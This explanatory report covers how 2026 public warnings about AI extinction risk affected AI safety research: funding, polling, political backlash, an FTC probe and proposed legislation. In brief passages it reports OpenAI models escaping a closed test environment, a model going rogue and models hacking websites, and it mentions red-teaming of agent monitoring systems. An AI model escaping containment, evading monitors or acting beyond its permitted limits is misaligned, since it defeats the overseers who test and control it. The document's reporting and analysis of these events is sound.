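Wealth from AI companies could transform AI safety research. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Most of that money would probably go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they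 will give away 80 per cent of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety as a cause. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, says the movement is still recovering from FTX's collapse.

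Berger's $40 billion is a projection that depends on both companies selling shares to the public. The pledged shares will also be worth less if AI companies do badly. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is therefore becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If warnings convinced a government to halt the training of stronger models, the shares would probably fall, and safety researchers could lose promised donations just when the government wanted more of their work. American nuclear safety research had a similar weakness once plant owners' fees paid for it. Donors could reduce the risk by selling their shares early and holding other investments.

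### Safety teams inside the companies

AI companies employ many safety researchers and give them access to models that outsiders can't study. This support can disappear even if there is no public backlash. In July 2023, weeks after its head signed the extinction statement, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

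OpenAI moved some of the remaining researchers to other teams, and Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar work, so this was not a complete loss. The extinction warning probably helped to create the team, or at least made it good publicity. But according to Leike, competition for resources with people building products harmed it.

### How small the field is

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field for several years, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. His estimate for 2022 was 400. He mostly counted people at organizations with a recognizable interest in catastrophic risks, so he missed many academics who make AI systems more reliable without calling their work AI safety.

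Nobody publishes a reliable total for safety spending, because AI companies don't disclose what their safety teams cost. If each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count cost $500,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads, the field would have spent about $550 million in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly data centres for AI, or about $700 for every dollar spent on safety by this estimate. The $500,000 figure is a guess, and some of the data centres serve ordinary customers. But even if safety spending were five times higher, it would be less than 1 per cent of these four companies' investment.

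The same four companies invested about $150 billion in 2022, so their investment grew about as fast as the number of safety researchers over the next three years. Much of the 2022 money went to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so investment in AI alone grew considerably faster. Safety research has grown a lot since the warnings became prominent, but capabilities work has probably grown even more.

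### Who joins, and who stays away

The field nearly tripled in three years, so the warnings have not stopped people from joining it. But interest was already growing before the extinction statement, which seems to have made little difference to the average AI researcher in its first few months. In surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, the share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022, and was 70 per cent in late 2023, after the statement.

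A few senior people changed direction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed the statement, moved his research towards safety, and in June 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit safety laboratory with about $30 million from donors. Someone of his standing can attract students and make the subject respectable, effects that a count of researchers doesn't measure.

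Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made the best-known argument that talk of extinction repels researchers in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They worry that tying AI safety to extinction may exclude people who care about safety but approach it differently. It may also mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt that AI could end humanity to resist safety measures. Their review of several hundred papers found much practical work on current systems, such as making models harder to fool.

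Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review supports their claim that safety research is much broader than its reputation. They studied papers and did not ask researchers about their career choices, so the review does not show that this reputation kept anyone away. The effect they describe is plausible, but it would be hard to see in the growth figures, because a field can triple in size and still put off most of the engineers who would have been best at the work.

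Some researchers may not know the arguments about catastrophic risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The sample is small, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

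Pay is another reason to turn down a safety job. AI safety has to recruit from an industry that is growing very fast, unlike nuclear engineering, which lost students when its industry stopped growing. Safety research requires many of the same skills as improving AI models, and companies pay enormous sums for those skills. Universities and small non-profits can rarely match those offers, and a government centre with $15 million and no permanent head is even less able to.

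## The public warnings of 2026 and the political reaction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post spread further than any earlier resignation over AI safety, and within days senators, company heads and the president had all taken up the subject. The episode is the closest thing so far to a direct test of how a prominent warning affects safety research, but the warning's effects are hard to separate from existing opposition, because many Americans had already turned against AI over electricity bills and jobs.

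### Data centres and jobs

Opposition to data centres grew quickly early in the year. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that three organizations tracking opinion on them found an even three-way split turning into majority opposition in February and March. By late summer, 64 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants.

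Politicians acted on this before Coxon resigned. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new construction.

Fear of job losses was growing too. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 62 to 75 per cent.

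Public opinion of AI had also grown more negative. In YouGov (2025) polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

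A large part of the public was hostile to AI and wanted more regulation months before the September warnings. Someone who told a pollster in the autumn that AI was dangerous may have been thinking about extinction, job losses or electricity bills.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The hostility turned violent early on 10 April, when an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The bomb set fire to a gate but hurt nobody, and police soon arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the risk of human extinction from AI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of stronger models, condemned the attack. It said the suspect had posted on its public chat server but had no role in the organization.

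Some supporters of rapid AI development blamed "doomers", a dismissive name for people who predict an AI catastrophe. They argued that somebody who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that violence is justified. Campaigners answered that they ask for laws and treaties and reject violence. The suspect appears to have taken the warnings seriously, but many other people have done so without attacking anyone. It is also hard to blame campaigners alone, since Altman himself signed the extinction statement of 2023.

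The attacker targeted a man who builds AI, and the commentators then criticised people who warn about it. A warning can therefore contribute to a backlash against both groups within days. Neither reaction seems to have changed public opinion much. In June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 per cent a year before.

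### The insiders' warnings

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter came shortly after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

Coxon's post in September made much the same argument as earlier resignation statements, several of them by more senior people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg gives two explanations, neither of which depends on whether Coxon was right. The dispute over data centres had already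 created an audience for the post, and an availability cascade, in which a belief spreads because it already seems popular, may then have spread it further.

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic also backed him by name, which made the post harder to dismiss as one man's grievance. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

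The heads of the companies then joined in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development. An employee who accuses a company of recklessness usually has to fight its management, but here the management publicly accepted part of the accusation. Their agreement also meant that opponents could treat the companies and their critics as one group with a shared interest in regulation.

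### First reactions in politics

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg calls the American response immediate and bipartisan. That is true of the alarm, but Cruz's comment did not commit him to supporting regulation.

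The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen was more specific. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that he wants to "pump the brakes" until there are rules, including mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. Such a regime would need many more people who can do safety research.

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. By late September, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

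### How far opinion moved

The polls published after Coxon's resignation found widespread concern about AI. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates this result, since people can see a moderate risk without being terrified. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

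But a majority had given a similar answer almost a year earlier. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The questions differ too much for 53, 63 and 73 per cent to show a rising trend. YouGov asked how likely the outcome was, Politico asked how large the risk was, and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that could happen. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably call it unlikely, a moderate risk and very concerning.

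Many people also have no settled view. In the same YouGov survey, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24 per cent must therefore have called both likely. Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever statement they were shown.

Repeated or nearly repeated poll questions are better evidence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September. Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about extinction over three years.

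| Opinion | Pollster | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | Pew Research Center, then AP-NORC | 63% in February 2026 | 64% |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

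The figures in the first two rows barely change. Even the comparison between Pew and AP-NORC is rough, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast, so the differences between pollsters are larger than any change in September.

Concern about extinction did grow among liberals, but over three years, and among the public as a whole it fell before rising again. When YouGov first asked Americans in 2023 how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race", 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. None of these polls can separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the earlier incidents. Worry was also growing in Britain in the week of the September warnings, according to YouGov's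 *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

The warnings probably did more to put AI on people's minds than to change what they thought of it. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggests that the subject gained more prominence in one week of September than in the previous year. That can matter to politicians even if opinions stay the same, because voters who have long disliked AI may now start choosing candidates based on it.

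### What worried people want

The answers about policy are fairly encouraging for safety research. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. The question included a drawback, so people were not just approving of safety in the abstract. When Quinnipiac offered four views on the pace of AI, 47 per cent chose slowing down, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. The CBS poll also found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

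Most of the distrust was aimed at the companies' leaders. Only 24 per cent of people in the Quinnipiac poll had some or a lot of trust in them. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 per cent), even though Coxon's warning and the incidents had drawn attention to the danger from agents.

These answers suggest that the public doesn't want to punish the people who test AI. Public opinion of safety researchers who work for the companies is less clear, because the published results don't cover those researchers or public funding for research. Someone who trusts independent standards and distrusts Anthropic's chief executive could trust or distrust Anthropic's alignment team.

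### A growing gap between the parties

Walter and colleagues found only a small political gap in ratings of AI scientists in early 2025, but there are now signs of a wider gap in views of AI itself. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

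The partisan gap may have widened only recently. Around the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. If the two polls were comparable, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 22 in four months, mostly because Republicans became less worried. But the polls used different samples and wording, so the true change could be much smaller. Still, one would expect the gap to widen after a Republican president told his supporters not to worry.

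A partisan split would make safety research easier to attack. A Republican legislator takes little risk in cutting a testing centre's budget if only Democrats support the centre. But the split doesn't extend to every question, since similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. In Engagious's focus groups, conservatives also came to accept several safety policies, even though warnings from company heads did not persuade them.

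### The campaign against effective altruism

In mid-September Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

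Effective altruism is a convenient target for opponents of AI regulation. Many of its members work on AI safety, some inside the leading companies, and 70 per cent of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left. Opponents can therefore present a technical worry as the project of a small, unpopular political group. Forlini describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

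Some of the hostility predates Coxon's post. In February, during the dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's technology, Pete Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military into submission. The September attacks repeated the effective altruism label that the administration had already used.

Forlini also suggests that the campaign may have backfired, because hostility to AI seems to have grown since it began. The evidence is the Politico poll, but Common Dreams had already reported its result on 16 September, when the campaign had barely started, and a single poll can't show that hostility grew. The attacks may have had no effect on the public as a whole, or may have worked only on Republicans.

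### Johnston's analysis of the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, made the most detailed attempt to find out who was attacking the people who issued the warnings. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

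All these arguments had circulated before, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably drew attention to METR in particular. This is the clearest sign that blame moved from the people who gave the warning to an organization that measures the danger.

Many of the most active accounts had links to the AI industry or the White House. They included the industry-backed political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that political advocacy, and the *All-In* podcast. Other active accounts had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to left-wing critics who dismissed the safety fears as industry hype.

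Johnston also describes long threads that claimed to expose safety groups, and tabloid stories about them that he suspects somebody planted. Both presented the warnings as a paid campaign to promote left-wing politics or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. This is partly accurate, because a few rich donors do fund a large share of AI safety research and advocacy, and Johnston agrees that such groups deserve scepticism. But people can't tell from a researcher's funding whether a model escaped from its test environment.

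The study shows that well-connected people joined in the attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they organized the attacks. Johnston looked for accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. A sudden rise in attacks after the most widely read AI post of the year could also happen without coordination, since people with the same interests tend to react to the same news. A count of posts also doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind.

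Johnston isn't neutral either. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. In 2025, during its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the group. Johnston does disclose evidence against his thesis, such as the critics without industry ties. His description of the posts seems more reliable than his suggestion of a concerted campaign.

### The FTC investigation

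The government action that comes closest to punishing a safety organization is an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the potential dangers of AI (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Unlike the two companies, METR does not sell a chatbot.

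The agency had opened the investigation earlier in 2026, before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so the investigation can't have begun as a reaction to Coxon's post or to the attacks on METR that followed. Officials might have been responding to earlier warnings, to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, or to ordinary concerns about chatbots. But the public confirmation and all the known demands came after Coxon's resignation, so the warnings may still have affected how hard the agency pushed.

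On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that unnamed people at other AI companies had received similar demands. OpenAI and Anthropic were then still the only companies known to have received demands for documents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC had said that third-party AI organizations would receive demands later, but it had not confirmed any to METR.

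It is unclear which kind of backlash this would be. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has echoed the view, shared by many of the people issuing warnings, that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. If he means it, METR may have been drawn in because it holds evidence about the companies, or because officials see it as part of the same industry. If the aim is to harass people who call for regulation, the same documents would serve that purpose.

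The administration's other actions don't settle the question. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House on 29 September, less than two weeks after the president's "hoax" post became news. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new government group that Ferguson co-chairs, ordered AI companies to report and fix safety incidents immediately. Officials who mocked fears of an AI takeover were evidently willing to act when models hacked websites.

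Even an investigation opened in good faith could damage METR's work. Companies let METR see confidential systems because they expect it to keep their secrets. They may show it less if they think a federal agency can demand METR's notes.

### Congress and the midterm elections

Support for safety measures also became more organized in Congress. Twenty-six members of the House of Representatives founded an AI safety caucus, an informal group that can coordinate members but cannot pass laws or budgets. Seven of the founders are Republicans, which is more than a token number, but the caucus is still mostly Democratic.

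By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how far the government could intervene:

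| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive measure |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

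All three proposals would create work for people who can test models, so they are closer to what the people who issued the warnings hoped for than to a backlash. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three proposals is law, and Trump opposes slowing AI down, so any of them would be hard to enact while he is president.

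Democrats won the midterm elections in November. The result may help these bills, but it was not a vote on the warnings. Data centres featured in several important races, and their construction had been a local issue for months before Coxon resigned. Reuters reported that investors feared the Democratic victory would slow that construction. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

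### What safety organizations have lost so far

By early December there were no public reports that a safety organization had lost funding or staff because of the September warnings, or that Anthropic had dismissed Hubinger, Marks or Benton for supporting Coxon. CAISI's worst troubles, the removal of Collin Burns and the order to stop publishing, came in April and June, before the warnings.

Outside testers also kept at least some of their access. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* in October, three weeks after the FTC confirmed its investigation. That report exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, but it describes the system as it stood in July, so it is only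 weak evidence that OpenAI would grant METR the same access now.

Three months is too short to see most of the possible damage. Budgets take a year to pass, and a researcher who decides against a job at METR because of the attacks leaves no public record. Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers, told investors that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. METR is much smaller and takes no money from AI companies, so if it has to answer a 50-page demand, the legal fees will probably come from donations meant for testing.

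## Would a backlash fall on capabilities work or on safety work?

Legal fees that would hurt METR would be a minor expense for OpenAI or Anthropic. But a hostile public has more ways to hurt the companies, since it can deny them land and electricity and stop buying their products. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether safety research or capabilities work would lose more.

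### Why capabilities work might pay

Capabilities work depends on data centres, which are easy to see, take up land, use a great deal of electricity and need permission from officials who answer to local voters. An interpretability laboratory is just an office with computers. Opponents held up 75 data-centre projects in three months, but they had no similar way to hold up safety research and no obvious reason to try.

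Companies also need customers, and European shoppers badly hurt the GM crop industry by refusing to buy its products. AI companies are probably less vulnerable to a boycott, because shoppers could easily switch to food without GM ingredients, while an employee whose firm has adopted AI would find it harder to stop using it.

Regulators have acted against the companies first. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as Curi reported. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Neither action was clearly a response to talk of extinction. But consumer law applies most naturally to organizations that sell to the public, which most safety researchers don't do.

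Fear can also raise demand for safety research. European funding for GM safety studies roughly quadrupled while GM food was least popular, and American nuclear safety research grew for two years after Three Mile Island, though the gain did not last.

### Why safety work might pay

AI safety research employs roughly 1,100 people and relies on a few large donors, so a single decision can seriously harm it. For example, the White House removed Collin Burns, the new head of the American testing centre, after four days. By contrast, a company that loses a data centre site can usually look in another county.

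Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models, and the companies that own those models decide who gets it. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The company says it fired them for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for their concerns about safety. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

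The firings became public a month after Coxon's resignation, but the reports don't connect the two. A company can also have good reasons to protect its secrets. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the three fired researchers warned their dismissals might have a "chilling" effect on other employees. If so, outside researchers will learn less about what the models do, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

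Many critics also treat people who test AI and people who warn about it as one group. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation, traces the funding of several groups that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. The claim has some basis. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation pays for much AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A shared donor gives opponents an easy reason to ignore a test result, even though it doesn't make the result wrong.

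### How the cases compare

In this table, deployment means selling, building or using the technology.

| Case | Who warned | Who got the blame | Deployment | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Biologists in the field | University laboratories, briefly | Little delay | Containment became part of every experiment |
| GM crops in Europe | Environmental groups, a few scientists | Companies, and institutes with field trials | Almost no planting outside Spain and Portugal | More money, fewer places to work outdoors |
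| American nuclear power | Campaigners and some insiders, then an accident | Plant owners and regulators | No new reactor approvals for three decades | Grew until 1981, then shrank |
| Nanotechnology | Drexler, then Joy | Drexler | No visible effect | More toxicology, no feasibility study for Drexler |
| Solar geoengineering | Indigenous and environmental groups, some academics | Researchers | None to stop | More British money, few outdoor tests |
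| Virus research | Epidemiologists and other scientists | Virologists and their funders | None to stop | Funding halts that also hit protective work |
| AI, 2023 to 2026 | Researchers, employees, company heads | Company heads, effective altruists, METR | Local delays to data centres, mostly for other reasons | A larger field, a weaker American testing centre |

Backlashes against GM crops and nuclear power, which were both large commercial industries, hurt the products more than the safety budgets. Solar geoengineering and altered viruses had no commercial product, so critics could only attack the research. AI has an enormous industry, which suggests that a backlash against the technology would mainly hurt the companies.

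Budgets are an incomplete measure, though. An AI evaluator could be well funded and still have no access to any company's models, which would be the equivalent of Europe's empty trial fields. A backlash can also hurt the people who gave the warnings and leave the rest of the field untouched. Drexler lost his standing while government funding for other nanotechnology kept growing.

### A $2 million bill for two organizations

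The design of a rule matters as well as the motive behind it. For example, a hypothetical law might require everyone who works with powerful AI models to hire security staff, keep records and pay for a yearly audit, costing each organization $2 million a year. A non-profit that tests models on a budget of $10 million would pay the same amount as a company that builds models and spends $10 billion.

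The non-profit loses 20 per cent of its budget, while the company loses 0.02 per cent, or less than two hours of its spending. If each researcher costs $500,000, including computing, the non-profit has to let four of its 20 researchers go. The law could have these effects even if everyone who voted for it admired safety research.

Now suppose the law exempts non-profit testers, but each must spend $200,000 on lawyers to show that it qualifies. The loss falls to 2 per cent, or less than half a researcher. Or suppose there is no exemption, but the government also offers safety grants and the non-profit wins $3 million a year. It ends up $1 million better off than before and can hire two more people. But if the audit bill comes in January and the grant a year later, the non-profit may still have to dismiss people it will soon want to rehire.

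Rules that delay products would cost the company far more. If the law delayed a product with sales of $6 billion a year by one month, the company would lose $500 million in sales, while the non-profit would lose nothing because it has nothing to sell. Fixed costs are hardest on small organizations, and delays on companies with products. Europe's GM rules imposed both, so they drove out universities and large companies alike.

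### Rules and pauses that would hit both

Much AI safety research happens inside the companies, so a law that stops their work could stop the safety research too. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She points out that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and have to watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which she thought they could already align fairly well.

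As evidence, Belrose cites the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in her view, produced mostly useless or misleading theories. She also expected that during a pause, researchers would need government approval for safety work, in case it made AI more powerful, and that this would slow the work as drug regulation slows medicine.

She thinks capabilities work would partly escape a pause. Some of it would move to countries without a pause, along with the least cautious researchers, and some would continue illegally. Chips would also keep improving. If the computing speed you can buy for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years. Companies could then train much stronger models as soon as the pause ended, leaving researchers little time to find and fix problems.

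The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak, because researchers in a pause today would still have very capable models to study. Her worry about approval has better support, since American tuberculosis researchers waited about a year for new rules that politicians had demanded mainly because of pandemic viruses. Events since 2023 support both sides. If development had stopped at GPT-4, the OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment would not have existed, which would have prevented the escape but also left researchers unable to study the model. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety research needs stronger models more than it needs time.

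A pause might also put the companies that care most about safety at a disadvantage. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, includes the argument that these companies are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would only help their rivals.

A pause in AI development can also stop safety work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats that Constantin describes. Unless it made exceptions, its safety researchers couldn't test those models either. The Democrats asked OpenAI to continue the pause until there was independent oversight, which would create work for outside testers.

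### The case for campaigning in public

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, argued for public campaigning in 2023. She wanted a worldwide, indefinite pause on the most powerful models until it was safe to continue, and expected this to give safety research more time. She conceded that a pause could end in a dangerous jump in AI's abilities, and suggested that governments could allow scheduled increases in computing power to prevent this.

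Elmore also thought public pressure would help outside testers. A company can turn testers away when the public isn't paying attention, but it may want their approval when it faces angry voters. Many people had told her that blunt campaigners would make AI companies stop cooperating with everyone in AI safety. She replied that in animal welfare, some groups protest against meat companies while others work with them, and the protesters make the cooperating groups look reasonable.

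METR's experience in 2026 only partly fits this. After the loudest warnings so far, OpenAI still let METR publish a critical report on OpenAI's monitoring. But political attacks on METR increased after the warnings, despite its moderate position.

Elmore considered politics the biggest danger. She imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and turning his opponents against it. Instead he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, which may have turned his supporters against the cause.

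Others doubt that the field should have a popular movement. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects such a movement to drop extinction risk for more popular causes. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, answers that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. With three major proposals already before Congress, McCoy is probably right, but that doesn't mean the people who test models have to run the campaign.

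### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the warnings help AI companies. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. In Serazio's view, people who hear that AI can wipe out civilization will assume that it can also handle their emails, and investors will want a share of it.

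The science writer Philip Ball is harsher. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed on the public. He complains that journalists assume the people who make AI know its dangers best, and he cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticized how news coverage constructs expertise.

If these critics are right, catastrophe messaging would bring money into capabilities work rather than hurt it, and safety researchers would look like they were helping AI companies sell their products.

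In October, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to such charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He first cites researchers who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He then shows that some company heads worried about AI long before they had companies. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. Alexander adds that such a plot would be very stupid.

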